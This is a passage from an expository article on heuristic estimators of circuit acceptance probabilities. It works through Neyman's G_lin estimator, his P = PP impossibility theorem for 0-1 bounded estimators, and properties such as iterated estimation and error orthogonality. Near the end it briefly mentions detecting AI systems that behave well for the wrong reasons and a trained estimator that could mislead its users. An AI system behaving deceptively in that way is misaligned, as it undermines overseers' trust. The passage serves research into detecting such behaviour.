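Mβ = (μ(A₁)p̂(C[A₁]), …, μ(Aₘ)p̂(C[Aₘ])).

If there are several solutions, it takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. It then returns the average prediction over the inputs that agree with A, which is the sum of βⱼ · μ(A, Aⱼ)/μ(A) over all j.

This construction gives both linearity and respect for proofs. The estimator is linear because C, C[xᵢ = 0] and C[xᵢ = 1] share a base circuit, and hence a set of scores, and the average over all inputs is the mean of the averages over the two halves. It respects proofs because the equations for β make the final estimate for every circuit on the list equal to its p̂, and these p̂ values satisfy every proved inequality. A proof can therefore serve as its own argument, without translation.

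### A two-input example

Let C be the circuit x₁ OR x₂, which outputs 1 on three of its four inputs. The only argument is a proof that p(C[x₁ = 1]) = 1, which holds because an OR gate outputs 1 whenever one of its inputs is 1.

The list then mentions only one partial assignment, x₁ = 1, which agrees with half of the inputs. The matrix M is the single number ½, so the second step adds no equations. The third step sets p̂(C[x₁ = 1]) = 1. In the fourth step, the equation ½β = ½ · 1 gives the score β = 1. The model therefore predicts 1 for the two inputs with x₁ = 1, and 0 for the other two because they agree with no scored assignment. The estimate for C is the average of the four predictions, ½. This obeys linearity because ½ is also the average of the estimates for C[x₁ = 0] and C[x₁ = 1], which are 0 and 1.

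The table shows how the predictions change as further proofs arrive.

| Proofs supplied so far | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p(C[x₁ = 1]) = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Also p(C[x₂ = 1]) = 1 | 4/3 | ⅔ | ⅔ | 0 | ⅔ |
| Also C(1,1) = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ¾ |

With two proofs, the equations are ½β₁ + ¼β₂ = ½ and ¼β₁ + ½β₂ = ½, so both scores are ⅔. The input (1,1) agrees with both partial assignments, so its prediction is 4/3, although a circuit can only output 0 or 1. The predictions still match each proved fact, since they average 1 over the two inputs with x₁ = 1 and over the two with x₂ = 1. Running the circuit on (1,1) and supplying the result corrects the prediction and brings the estimate for C to the true value. But that argument covers only one input, and a larger circuit could need a great many such arguments.

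### Why it runs in polynomial time

The algorithm has one unknown for each circuit that appears in the proofs, and it never lists the 2ⁿ inputs. If the proofs contain 50 circuits that come from one base circuit with 100 inputs, M is a 50 × 50 matrix, and each entry requires only a comparison of two partial assignments. Checking a formal proof takes time proportional to its length, and standard linear algebra handles the second and fourth steps.

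For the third step, Neyman uses the ellipsoid method, though any polynomial-time algorithm for linear programs would work. The method surrounds the region of possible solutions with an ellipsoid and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method cuts away the part of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and repeats with a smaller ellipsoid. It is guaranteed to find a solution in polynomial time if one exists.

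A solution always exists, because the true acceptance probabilities form one. They satisfy the proved inequalities as long as the proof system proves only true statements. To show that they also satisfy the equations from the second step, Neyman takes the scores that give the best least-squares fit to the circuit's outputs over all 2ⁿ inputs. The equations require only that the probabilities match the average predictions from some set of scores, and the predictions from these scores have the correct average on every partial assignment in the list. This part of the proof uses a table with 2ⁿ rows, but the algorithm never builds it.

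Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that a similar check is NP-complete, but their problem required all 2ⁿ unknown probabilities to be non-negative. G_lin sets no limits on its predictions for individual inputs, so it never has to search for a solution in which all 2ⁿ predictions are between 0 and 1. This is also why it can predict 4/3.

### What informative arguments can achieve

G_lin can give useful estimates when supplied with well-chosen proofs. Neyman shows this using all the 3CNF formulas that have the same variables in the same places but differ in which occurrences are negated. If each formula has k clauses, their average acceptance probability is (⅞)ᵏ, because for any setting of the variables, random negations make each clause true with probability ⅞, independently of the others.

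This average is a reasonable default for any one formula, and each variable can supply a refinement. The refined estimate for x₁ is the average over only those formulas that negate x₁ in the same places as the formula in question. For the earlier example,

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄),

the default is 49/64. The variable x₁ appears once plain and once negated, which lowers the average to 48/64. Since x₂ appears plain in both clauses, it raises the average to 50/64. The variables x₃ and x₄ appear only once each and leave it at 49/64.

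Linear regression, which finds the linear combination with the smallest average squared error, adds all of these changes to the default. Here they cancel, so the estimate stays at 49/64, while the true value is 48/64. Neyman suggests refining such estimates with features based on pairs of variables. Averaging over the formulas that match the signs of both x₁ and x₂ gives the true value.

The method does better on average than this example suggests. Neyman generated ten thousand random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, and found that the regression estimates explained 78% of the variance in the true acceptance probabilities. The estimates can still fall outside 0 to 1, because when the true probability is 0.1, estimates of −0.2 and 0.4 have the same squared error.

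G_lin gives exactly the same estimate if the choices of negation become extra inputs to one larger base circuit, so that any particular formula is this circuit with the extra inputs fixed. The arguments are proofs of the default and of the refined average for each variable. The fourth step then produces the regression formula, which nobody programmed in.

This works because the averages are easy to compute and prove. For more complex features, the averages and correlations would themselves need heuristic estimates, and Neyman found no satisfactory way to obtain them. It is unclear which family of circuits to average over, the correlations may be harder to estimate than the original circuit, and the process would still need default guesses to start from.

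### Estimates that move for no reason

The OR circuit also illustrates a serious defect, which is that an uninformative proof can change the estimate. With the single proof that p(C[x₁ = 1]) = 1, the estimate for C was ½. Suppose we add a proof that p(C[x₁ = 0]) is between 0 and 1, which is true of every acceptance probability. This puts C[x₁ = 0] on the list, so the third step must choose a value t for it, and any t from 0 to 1 satisfies the constraints. The estimate for C becomes (1 + t)/2, which could be anything from ½ to 1, depending on which solution the ellipsoid method reaches.

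Neyman considers a less arbitrary choice, the centroid (centre of mass) of the region of solutions. An efficient algorithm can't compute it exactly but can approximate it by sampling from the region. In the example, the centroid has t = ½, so the uninformative argument moves the estimate for C from ½ to ¾. That happens to be the right answer for x₁ OR x₂. But a circuit that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂ also satisfies p(C[x₁ = 1]) = 1, and there the same argument would move the estimate away from the true value of ½.

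In another example from Neyman, nothing is known about three circuits C₁, C₂ and C₃, so the centroid estimate for each is ½. Someone then supplies the inequalities that always hold for their conjunction, the circuit that outputs 1 when all three do. Its acceptance probability is at most that of each circuit, and at least p(C₁) + p(C₂) + p(C₃) − 2. These inequalities give no information about C₁, yet they raise its centroid estimate from ½ to 14/25.

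The shift comes from the shape of the enlarged region. If all three probabilities are 0.2, the conjunction's probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If they are all ⅔, it can be anywhere from 0 to ⅔, and if they are all 0.9, it must be between 0.7 and 0.9. So the region is thickest where the three probabilities are somewhat above ½, which pulls the centroid upwards. Choosing a more principled point does not help if an irrelevant argument can change the region.

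### Too many algorithms pass

G_lin also has a strange default. Without arguments there are no scores, so its estimate for every circuit is 0, even for x₁ OR NOT x₁, which always outputs 1. The two properties equally allow a more sensible default, such as ½, or an absurd one. For example, in a modified version of the algorithm, not taken from the thesis, the prediction for every input starts at 17 and the scores are chosen to account for the difference between 17 and the values of p̂. In the OR example with one proof, the estimate for C[x₁ = 1] is still 1, but the estimate for C[x₁ = 0] is 17 and the estimate for C is 9. This version also runs in polynomial time and satisfies linearity and respect for proofs.

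G_lin also ignores every argument that is not a proof. Consider a circuit that computes the hash function SHA-256 and outputs 1 if the first 128 bits of the result, read as a number, exceed the last 128. If we treat the output bits as independent coin flips, the circuit outputs 1 with probability about ½. Neyman thinks there is probably no short proof that the true probability even lies between ⅓ and ⅔. Heuristic estimators were supposed to formalise this kind of independence argument, but G_lin discards it in its first step and, without a proof to replace it, returns 0.

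Linearity and respect for proofs are therefore compatible with efficiency, but they rule out too few estimators. Christiano and colleagues called the pair "insufficiently stringent" in 2024, and noted that an estimator with both properties may not capture any reasonable way of forming expectations. The obvious next requirement is that every estimate of a probability be between 0 and 1, which would exclude the estimates of 4/3, 9 and 17. However, Neyman proved that no polynomial-time estimator can have all three properties unless P = PP.

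## Why requiring estimates between 0 and 1 makes estimation as hard as counting

An estimator is 0-1 bounded if 0 ≤ G(C | Π) ≤ 1 for every Boolean circuit C and every set of arguments Π, including the empty set. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Theorem 9.4.2), Neyman proved that no polynomial-time estimator combines this property with linearity and respect for proofs, unless P = PP.

The result is surprising because the bounds are trivial, and an estimator that respects proofs already obeys them for any circuit if it receives the one-line proof that they hold. But 0-1 boundedness covers every circuit at once, including the 2ⁿ circuits that result from fixing all the inputs of a circuit with n input bits. Linearity relates the estimates for these 2ⁿ circuits to the estimate for the original. Neyman's proof uses this relation to turn a bounded estimator into a program that counts the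 satisfying assignments of 3CNF formulas, which is #P-hard.

### One circuit for a whole family of formulas

In a 3CNF formula with n variables and k clauses, each containing three different variables, the layout specifies which variable is in each position, and the signs specify which occurrences are negated. Neyman builds a circuit F that fixes the layout and takes the signs as inputs. F has n input bits x for the variables and 3k input bits b for the signs, where 1 means plain and 0 means negated. It outputs 1 if x satisfies the formula with signs b.

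Each occurrence of a variable is true exactly when the variable equals that occurrence's sign bit, which is 1 if the variable is plain and 0 if it is negated. A clause therefore fails exactly when all three of its variables differ from their sign bits.

Fixing the sign bits of F gives a circuit F[b] that computes one particular formula. The acceptance probability of F[b] times 2ⁿ is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula.

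The proof uses only simple facts about F, such as p(F) = (⅞)ᵏ, the average over all formulas with the same layout.

Each of the other facts concerns a single clause. Choose a clause and any three values for its sign bits, then set its three variables to the opposite values. Call this partial assignment A. The chosen clause fails, so F[A] outputs 0 however the remaining bits are set, and p(F[A]) = 0. Each clause's sign bits can be chosen in eight ways, so there are 8k facts of this kind.

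Respect for proofs gives a set Π of 8k + 1 arguments, which guarantee that G(F | Π) ≥ (⅞)ᵏ and that G(F[A] | Π) ≤ 0 for each of the 8k partial assignments. A layout with 100 clauses needs only 801 arguments, and the same 801 work for all 2³⁰⁰ formulas with that layout.

### The proof

Suppose G has all three properties, and consider a complete input (x, b) that F rejects. At least one clause fails on this input. Let A be the partial assignment that sets the three sign bits and three variables of one failing clause to their values in (x, b). A is one of the 8k partial assignments above, so G(F[A] | Π) ≤ 0.

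Applying linearity to each remaining input bit in turn shows that G(F[A] | Π) is the average of the estimates for all complete inputs that agree with A. None of these estimates is negative, because G is 0-1 bounded, and their average is at most 0, so they must all equal 0. Since (x, b) agrees with A, its estimate is 0. The same reasoning applies to every input that F rejects.

Each input that F accepts has an estimate of at most 1, again because G is 0-1 bounded. By linearity, G(F | Π) is the average of the estimates for all complete inputs. The rejected inputs contribute nothing to this average, and the accepted ones make up a fraction (⅞)ᵏ of the total, so the average is at most (⅞)ᵏ. It equals (⅞)ᵏ only if every accepted input has an estimate of 1. Since Π contains an argument that keeps the average at or above (⅞)ᵏ, every accepted input must have an estimate of 1.

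The estimate for every complete input thus equals the circuit's actual output, although nobody supplied a run of the circuit on any input. For any choice of signs b, linearity then gives

G(F[b] | Π) = the average of F(x, b) over all 2ⁿ values of x = p(F[b]).

To count the satisfying assignments of a formula, a program can therefore write down F for the formula's layout, produce the 8k + 1 arguments, run G to get its estimate of F[b], and multiply that estimate by 2ⁿ. Everything except the call to G takes polynomial time. If G also runs in polynomial time, so does the whole program, and P = PP.

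The program has to query the estimator on F with its sign bits fixed, because the estimate could differ if the formula were written out as a separate circuit.

### Two clauses on the same three variables

The smallest interesting case has two clauses that both contain x₁, x₂ and x₃. Take the formula

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).

The left-hand clause fails only when all three variables are 0, and the right-hand clause fails only when x₁ and x₂ are 0 and x₃ is 1. The other six of the eight settings satisfy the formula, so its acceptance probability is ¾. As with the earlier two-clause formula, treating the clauses as independent gives 49/64, which is slightly too high because the clauses never fail together.

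There are 64 ways to choose the six signs. In 8 of them, the two clauses have the same signs, so the formula is one clause written twice and its acceptance probability is ⅞. In the other 56, the acceptance probability is ¾. The average over the family is (8 × ⅞ + 56 × ¾)/64 = 49/64, which equals the independence estimate, although no formula in the family has that acceptance probability.

The circuit F has nine input bits here and accepts 392 of its 512 complete inputs. Π contains one argument about this average and sixteen about failing clauses. Each of the sixteen fixes six bits, so it covers eight inputs, for a total of 128. Both clauses fail on eight inputs, which this total counts twice, so the sixteen arguments cover 120 different inputs, which are exactly the ones F rejects.

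The three properties therefore force an estimate of 0 for these 120 inputs and 1 for the other 392. With the signs of the example formula, the estimate is 0 for two of the eight settings and 1 for the other six. By linearity, the estimate for the formula is then 6/8 = ¾, which is the exact answer.

The gap can be much larger with more clauses. Eight clauses on the same three variables, one for each pattern of signs, together exclude all eight settings of those variables, so no assignment satisfies the formula. Treating the clauses as independent gives an acceptance probability of (⅞)⁸, or about 0.34, but the three properties force the estimate to be 0.

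### Dropping one property at a time

An efficient estimator can have any two of the three properties. If it doesn't have to respect proofs, it can return ½ for every circuit, even one that provably always outputs 1. This estimate is between 0 and 1, and it satisfies linearity because ½ is the average of ½ and ½.

Without linearity, an estimator can solve a linear program. It takes the proved inequalities, adds the bounds 0 and 1 for each circuit that appears in them, and finds values that satisfy all of these constraints. It returns the value found for each of these circuits and ½ for any other circuit. A solution always exists, because the true acceptance probabilities satisfy every constraint. The program stays small, because it needs bounds only for the circuits that appear in the inequalities.

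In the two-clause example, this estimator returns 49/64 for F but ½ for each of the 64 formulas F[b]. The average of the 64 estimates should equal the estimate for F. The midpoint estimator, which averages the best proved bounds, gives similarly incoherent estimates, and Christiano and colleagues called it "extremely unreasonable" in 2022.

Without 0-1 boundedness, the linear-programming estimator G_lin can be used. The table compares its estimates with those that the three properties together would force. The G_lin figures were calculated for this example, using the average and the sixteen zeros as equations, and do not appear in the thesis.

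| Complete inputs of F | Number | Actual output | Estimate from G_lin | Estimate with all three properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither clause fails | 392 | 1 | 63/64 | 1 |
| One clause fails | 112 | 0 | 7/64 | 0 |
| Both clauses fail | 8 | 0 | −49/64 | 0 |

The G_lin estimates agree with every proved fact. For example, each of the sixteen arguments covers seven inputs on which only one clause fails and one input on which both fail, and 7 × 7/64 − 49/64 = 0. But they give a different answer for the example formula, 49/64, which is the average of six settings with an estimate of 63/64 and two with an estimate of 7/64.

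The same is true when the two clauses are identical. Seven settings then have an estimate of 63/64 and one has −49/64, and these again average to 49/64. G_lin therefore gives the independence estimate for every formula in the family, but only because it may assign a negative number to the inputs on which both clauses fail.

The proof also fails if only the upper bound is dropped. Rejected inputs still have an estimate of 0, but the estimates for accepted inputs only need to average 1. For example, an estimator could assign 7 to each of the 56 accepted inputs where the clauses have the same signs, and 0 to the other 336. All the proved facts would still hold, but the estimate for the example formula would be 0. These seventeen arguments would therefore no longer determine the count, but this does not show that a non-negative estimator can be fast.

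### Why bounds are harder than equations

Any estimator that satisfies linearity implicitly assigns a number to each complete input of a circuit, and its other estimates are averages of these hidden values. A circuit with 100 input bits has 2¹⁰⁰ hidden values. If the arguments prove the acceptance probabilities of m circuits derived from it, they give m equations, each fixing the average hidden value over some set of inputs.

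These equations are easy to solve because a solution never needs more than m free numbers, namely the scores that G_lin gives to the m partial assignments. If any hidden values satisfy the equations, their least-squares fit from these scores does too. Linear algebra is therefore enough to find a solution of this compact form.

A compact solution can violate the bounds even when the true outputs satisfy them. In the two-clause example, the true outputs are all 0 or 1, so they satisfy both the bounds and the equations. But their least-squares fit, shown in the G_lin column of the table, includes the value −49/64. An estimator that must obey the bounds may therefore have to search beyond the compact solutions, among all possible choices of 2¹⁰⁰ hidden values.

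Even checking whether a compact solution obeys the bounds is hard. For any 3CNF formula, let the prediction for each input be the number of clauses that the input fails, minus 1. The prediction is −1 if the input satisfies the formula and at least 0 otherwise. A fast way to check that every prediction is at least 0 would therefore be a fast way to tell whether a formula is satisfiable.

The ellipsoid method can handle exponentially many constraints, but only with a fast procedure for finding a violated constraint whenever one exists. In this example, finding a violated constraint means finding a satisfying assignment, so the method does not avoid the difficulty. The check on clause probabilities that Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved NP-complete is hard for a similar reason.

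### The scope of the theorem

The theorem assumes that P ≠ PP, which is unproved. This assumption is necessary, because if P were equal to PP, exact evaluation would be an efficient estimator with all three properties. Such an estimator therefore exists if and only if P = PP.

Weakening respect for proofs is unlikely to help, because the argument only needs the estimator to respect proofs of the 8k + 1 facts, each of which concerns a single circuit and has a short, elementary proof. The result would still apply to an estimator that respected only simple proofs about one circuit at a time, provided that those included the proofs of these facts.

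A natural way to strengthen respect for proofs is to extend it to universal statements, so that one argument could keep the estimates for all the complete inputs of a circuit between 0 and 1. Adding that argument to Π would supply the bounds that the proof needs, even if the estimator were not bounded by default. Neyman therefore concludes that an efficient estimator that satisfies linearity cannot have this stronger property either.

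The theorem covers only estimators that satisfy the properties exactly. Suppose that estimates may fall below 0 by a tiny amount ε, and that fixing the bits in A leaves 100 bits free. The estimates for the 2¹⁰⁰ complete inputs that agree with A must still average at most 0. If all but one of them are −ε, the last can be as large as (2¹⁰⁰ − 1)ε. With ε = 10⁻³⁰ this is more than 1, so the argument no longer shows that the estimate for a rejected input is 0. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast estimator that very nearly satisfies all three properties, but it gives no reason to expect one.

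The theorem is also a worst-case result, so an estimator with all three properties might be fast on most formulas and slow only on rare, difficult ones. The theorem limits coherence rather than accuracy, since random sampling quickly estimates any circuit's acceptance probability to within a small additive error.

### Whether to give up boundedness

Neyman responds by giving up 0-1 boundedness, which he does not consider especially important. He would rather keep linearity and respect for proofs and look for other properties to add to them.

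One of his reasons, which also came up with linear regression, is that under squared error an estimate of −0.2 is no worse than 0.4 when the truth is 0.1. But squared error doesn't reflect that anyone can improve −0.2 by replacing it with 0, without knowing anything about the circuit, whereas improving 0.4 requires some information about whether it is too high or too low. Neyman himself calls such out-of-range estimates "obviously incorrect".

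He also points out that further information can correct the estimates for individual circuits. If the estimator respects proofs, a one-line proof that the circuit's acceptance probability is between 0 and 1 is enough. This works for any circuit someone cares about and is impractical only for all 2ⁿ complete inputs at once. But in G_lin, correcting one circuit's estimate can also change the estimates for other circuits, as it did in the OR example.

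Another repair is to clip the estimates, replacing negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. Clipping never makes an individual estimate worse, but it breaks linearity. When the two clauses in the example are identical, clipping changes the estimate of −49/64 to 0, which raises the average over the eight settings from 49/64 (about 0.77) to 441/512 (about 0.86), while the estimate for the formula itself stays at 49/64. This mismatch would do little harm if the algorithm kept the original numbers in its calculations and clipped only the final number that a person reads.

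Negative estimates cause more trouble when another calculation treats them as probabilities. If two unrelated circuits each have an estimate of −49/64, then under the presumption of independence the estimated probability that both output 1 is the product, about 0.59, even though each estimate alone suggests that its circuit hardly ever does. The rough measure of explanation that Christiano and colleagues suggested in 2022 uses the logarithm of an estimated probability, and a negative number has no real logarithm.

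The problem also arises in estimating a matrix's permanent, which is a sum of products of its entries. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues used regression to combine several estimates of the permanent. For some matrices with only positive entries, the combined estimate was negative, although the permanent of such a matrix is always positive. They thought an ad hoc change might fix this, but saw no principled way to do so.

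There is nevertheless a strong argument for giving up boundedness that does not depend on running time. In the two-clause example, nobody has pointed out that the clauses never fail together, so the presumption of independence makes 49/64 a sensible estimate. Yet any estimator with all three properties must return ¾, even with unlimited time. The seventeen arguments and the bounds together imply that answer, so an ideal reasoner would accept it. But a heuristic estimator is meant to avoid working out everything that the arguments imply.

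One suggestion is to train a machine-learning model as the estimator and penalise it for violating any of the three properties. The model might then satisfy all three approximately most of the time, which the theorem does not rule out. Boundedness would be easy to enforce, since a network's final layer can restrict its output to numbers between 0 and 1. The violations would then have to be of linearity or respect for proofs.

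Training would give no guarantee about circuits and arguments outside the training data, whereas respect for proofs is supposed to hold whatever further arguments anyone adds. And if ARC's aim is to detect when an AI system behaves well for the wrong reasons, a trained estimator could itself mislead its users. The person who suggested training acknowledged this risk but thought it might still make the original problem somewhat smaller.

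Estimates outside 0 to 1 therefore seem acceptable as intermediate values in a linear calculation, where their errors can cancel, but not as probabilities that people multiply or act on. Without boundedness, linearity and respect for proofs still allow a default estimate of 17, the kind of estimate that made boundedness attractive in the first place. Some other property has to exclude such estimates, and Neyman looks for one among the laws that conditional expectations obey.

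## Estimating one's own later estimates

Conditional expectations have the martingale property, which means that the present estimate of a Bayesian reasoner, who revises estimates by the rules of probability, equals the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose a mint makes a coin whose chance p of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An observer who doesn't know p gives heads a probability of ½. On learning p, the observer will change that probability to p, which might be 0.2 or 0.9 but is ½ on average. If the average were 0.6, the observer would have had reason to say 0.6 from the start.

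In 2024, Christiano and colleagues proposed the principle of unpredictable errors, which says that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They tried to make this informal principle exact by adapting laws of conditional expectation. They hoped that such a property, combined with linearity and respect for proofs, would rule out unreasonable estimators.

### Iterated estimation

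The law of iterated expectations is the general form of the martingale property. If H is a body of information and H′ is part of it, then

E[E[Y | H] | H′] = E[Y | H′].

The corresponding property of an estimator is iterated estimation. For every expression Y and all sets of arguments Π′ ⊆ Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G(Y | Π) is a program that runs the estimator on Y and Π and outputs the result. The outer estimator must estimate that output using only the arguments in Π′.

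In the sum of twenty digits, let π₁₀₁ and π₁₀₂ be the computations for √101 and √102. The estimate is 90.5 given π₁₀₁ alone and 90 given both, so iterated estimation requires

G(G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) | π₁₀₁) = 90.5.

The inner program outputs 90, so the required guess is wrong by 0.5. It is still the right guess for someone who has seen only π₁₀₁, because the sixth digit of √102 could be anything from 0 to 9. The later estimate could therefore be any integer from 86 to 95, and these ten values average 90.5.

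If Π and Π′ are the same set, linearity turns the property into G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0. The estimator's estimate of its own current error is then zero.

### An estimator that must not run itself

An efficient estimator has enough time to find the right answer here, although lack of time is the usual reason for its errors. The nested expression contains Y and the full text of Π, so the estimator could run itself on the larger set in polynomial time and report 90. Iterated estimation requires it to report 90.5 instead.

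Christiano and colleagues want this behaviour because combining arguments is hard in general, and an estimator should not try to work out what it would conclude from arguments it has not received. The estimator follows the same policy when it guesses 4.5 by default for a digit that is easy to compute.

The following argument is derived from the definitions, not taken from their paper. Suppose that an estimator always runs itself on nested expressions, so that G(G(Y | Π) | no arguments) = G(Y | Π). Iterated estimation then implies that G(Y | Π) = G(Y | no arguments) for every Π, so no argument can change an estimate. Suppose also that the estimator respects proofs. For any circuit, some proof, perhaps exponentially long, establishes the acceptance probability, and the estimator must return that probability when given the proof. It must therefore return the same value without any arguments.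 A polynomial-time estimator of this kind could count a circuit's accepting inputs exactly, so P would equal PP. Exact evaluation runs itself on nested expressions and satisfies iterated estimation, but only because arguments never affect its estimates.

The conflict arises because Π differs from the information H in the law for expectations. H determines which questions the reasoner will have answers to, such as the sixth digit of √102, and the law averages over all possible answers. Π contains the answers themselves, so the outer estimator has to process their text without using the information in it.

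This also means that someone can choose the arguments in Π based on their answers. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. An estimator that receives only those nine computations estimates the sum as 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, although the true value is 78. Anyone who knew how the arguments were chosen could predict that the estimate would rise above 90, but iterated estimation still requires the estimator to guess beforehand that its later estimate will be 90.

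Christiano and colleagues treat such cherry-picked arguments as a separate unsolved problem. The estimator might have to detect that the arguments were selected, or a measure that penalises long arguments might identify them as poor. That measure would help people search for good arguments, but it would not stop bad ones from misleading the estimator.

### Error orthogonality

An estimator can satisfy iterated estimation in an example and still make a predictable mistake. Suppose an estimator moves only halfway from 4.5 to the true digit when it receives a computation. Given π₁₀₁, it estimates the digit as 4.75 instead of 5. The ten possible changes average zero, so before the computation there is no reason to expect the estimate to rise or fall. But the later estimate of the sum will tend to be too low if the digit is high and too high if the digit is low.

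A stronger law of conditional expectation rules out this kind of mistake. It has no standard name, and Christiano and colleagues call it the projection law:

E[(Y − E[Y | H]) · E[X | H] | H′] = 0.

The first factor is the error that remains after learning H, and the second is an estimate of another quantity X from the same information. Under the law, their product averages zero. If it did not, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y. In the halfway example, subtracting 4.5 from the digit estimate and adding the result to the estimate of the sum corrects the mistake completely.

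The corresponding property is error orthogonality. For all expressions X and Y and all Π₁, Π₂ ⊆ Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The table applies this formula to the twenty digits, where Y is their sum and X is the sixth digit of √101. The estimator is again the ordinary one, whose estimate of a digit becomes the digit's actual value once it has the computation.

| Π, used to estimate Y | Π₁, used to estimate X | Π₂, used by the outer estimator | Outer estimate |
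|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | 0 |
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | none | 0 |
| none | none | π₁₀₁ | 2.25 |
| none | π₁₀₁ | none | 8.25 |

When all three sets contain π₁₀₁, the outer estimator can determine that the estimate of X is 5, and it estimates the error in Y as zero. When the outer estimator has no arguments, it can't determine what the estimate of X will be. But the estimate of Y will already take the digit into account, so the remaining error comes from the other nineteen digits and is unrelated to X.

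The last two rows break the condition that Π₁ and Π₂ lie inside Π, so the property does not require the expected product to be zero. In the third row, the outer estimator has an argument that the inner estimates lack. With this argument, the expected error in the estimate of Y is 90.5 − 90 = 0.5, which is multiplied by 4.5, the estimate of X. In the last row, the estimate of X uses π₁₀₁ but the estimate of Y does not. A high digit increases both the error and the estimate of X, so the expected product is positive. The paper gives no number for this case, but the expected product is 8.25, the variance of a digit, if all ten digits are equally likely.

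Setting X = 1 in the projection law gives the law of iterated expectations. The same step fails for estimators because G(1 | Π₁) is an unevaluated program inside the larger expression. Its output is 1, but neither linearity nor the rule for constants requires the outer estimator to treat it as 1. The same difficulty arose with the expression 2 · 2. Error orthogonality therefore implies iterated estimation only with an extra assumption, such as that the outer estimator treats G(1 | Π₁) as 1.

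### Pulling out known factors

Another law says that a reasoner can treat a quantity as a constant once its value is known. If H′ is again part of H, then

E[E[X | H′] · Y | H] = E[X | H′] · E[Y | H].

The reasoner who has all of H can work out what the estimate of X was given only H′, and can therefore move that number outside the expectation. The property for estimators, pulling out known factors, says that for all Π′ ⊆ Π,

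G(G(X | Π′) · Y | Π) = G(X | Π′) · G(Y | Π).

For example, let X again be the sixth digit of √101. With no arguments, its estimate is 4.5. Given π₁₀₁, the estimate of the sum is 90.5, so the estimate of the product must be 4.5 × 90.5 = 407.25. The outer estimator is given π₁₀₁, which shows that the digit is 5, but the product uses the earlier estimate of 4.5.

Here the outer estimator has the larger set of arguments, so it should run itself on the smaller set and use the result. Iterated estimation covers the reverse case, where the inner estimate has the larger set. Neither property applies if neither set contains the other. For example, an estimator that has only π₁₀₁ might have to guess its estimate of the sum given only π₁₀₂. A Bayesian would say 90, since the inner estimate doesn't use the digit of √101, and the digit of √102 could be any digit given π₁₀₁.

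For conditional expectations, the projection law follows from the other two laws. Given H, the estimate of X is known, so it comes outside the expectation and multiplies the expected error in Y, which is zero. Averaging over H′ still gives zero. For estimators, the same argument fails at this last step. The earlier steps show that a certain program outputs zero, but the smaller set of arguments may not show this, so the estimate of the output could be nonzero.

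### The special-case solution

Christiano and colleagues identify two difficulties with iterated estimation and error orthogonality, and expect them to affect pulling out known factors too. The first is that an estimator could satisfy the properties with a hard-coded rule. It could check whether the expression it is estimating has the form G(Y | Π), where Π contains the estimator's own arguments Π′, and if so, return G(Y | Π′).

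This special-case solution is fast because Y is shorter than G(Y | Π), so even a deeply nested expression needs only one extra step per layer. To preserve linearity, the estimator would also have to apply the rule inside sums, so that its estimate of Y − G(Y | Π) is zero.

The rule gives the required answer without making the estimator any better at reasoning about Y. Christiano and colleagues want the equation to follow from how the estimator treats expressions in general, and they compare this with a proof verifier. For any verifier V and purported proof π of a statement x, the statement "if V accepts π as a proof of x, then x is true" has a proof. If V accepts π, then π proves x, and therefore the whole statement. If V rejects π, a record of its run proves that the condition is false, which makes the statement true.

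A verifier could therefore approve every statement of this form without checking its proof and never approve a false one. It should still check the proof, as it would for any other statement. Similarly, an estimator should treat expressions about itself as it treats other expressions.

The comparison is limited, though, because the verifier has a proof to check, while iterated estimation must hold even when Π′ is empty. The estimator therefore needs a general default that makes the two estimates agree without an argument that they should, and nobody has described such a default.

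### Adding respect for proofs

Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether the special-case solution would work if the estimator also had to respect proofs. The following test is derived from the definitions and is not a result from their paper.

Suppose that Π′ ⊆ Π, and that Π′ contains a proof that G(Y | Π) = v, in the form of an argument that the estimator must respect. Respect for proofs then gives

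G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = v.

By iterated estimation, the left-hand side also equals G(Y | Π′), so

G(Y | Π′) = v.

Like a Bayesian, an estimator with both properties must therefore adopt its later estimate as soon as it has a proof of what that estimate will be, even if it lacks the arguments behind that estimate.

The simple special-case rule can fail this test. Suppose that Π contains all twenty digit computations, so the later estimate is 78. Suppose also that Π′ contains none of these computations but does contain a proof that the estimator returns 78 given Π. The proof is about a program's output, not square roots, so the estimator might ignore it when estimating the sum and return 90. The rule would then also give 90 for the nested expression, contradicting the proof.

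Such a proof has to refer to itself, because Π contains everything in Π′, including the proof. It can't be a step-by-step record of the estimator's run, since a record of reading the whole proof would be longer than the proof. But if someone has proved a general theorem that the estimator respects proofs, the proof could use it to show that the estimate is 78 for any set that includes the twenty computations. The proof can avoid including its own text by referring to the set through a short program that generates the set.

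A natural repair is to treat every proof about a later estimate of Y as a proof about Y. Although later estimates can be wrong, this does not cause contradictions with genuine proofs about Y when there is a single larger set, because Π contains every proof in Π′ and the later estimate must already respect them. Two larger sets could cause a contradiction. If Π′ proved that the estimate would be 91 given one larger set and 89 given another, the present estimate would have to equal both. An estimator with both properties must therefore never make such a pair of proofs possible, and it is unclear whether this is a serious restriction.

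No theorem shows that iterated estimation is incompatible with polynomial time, and none is possible for the property alone, because an estimator that returns 0 for every expression satisfies it. That estimator also satisfies linearity, error orthogonality and pulling out known factors, since both sides of every equation are 0. But it does not estimate constants correctly or respect proofs. Exact evaluation satisfies all of these properties, but it is slow.

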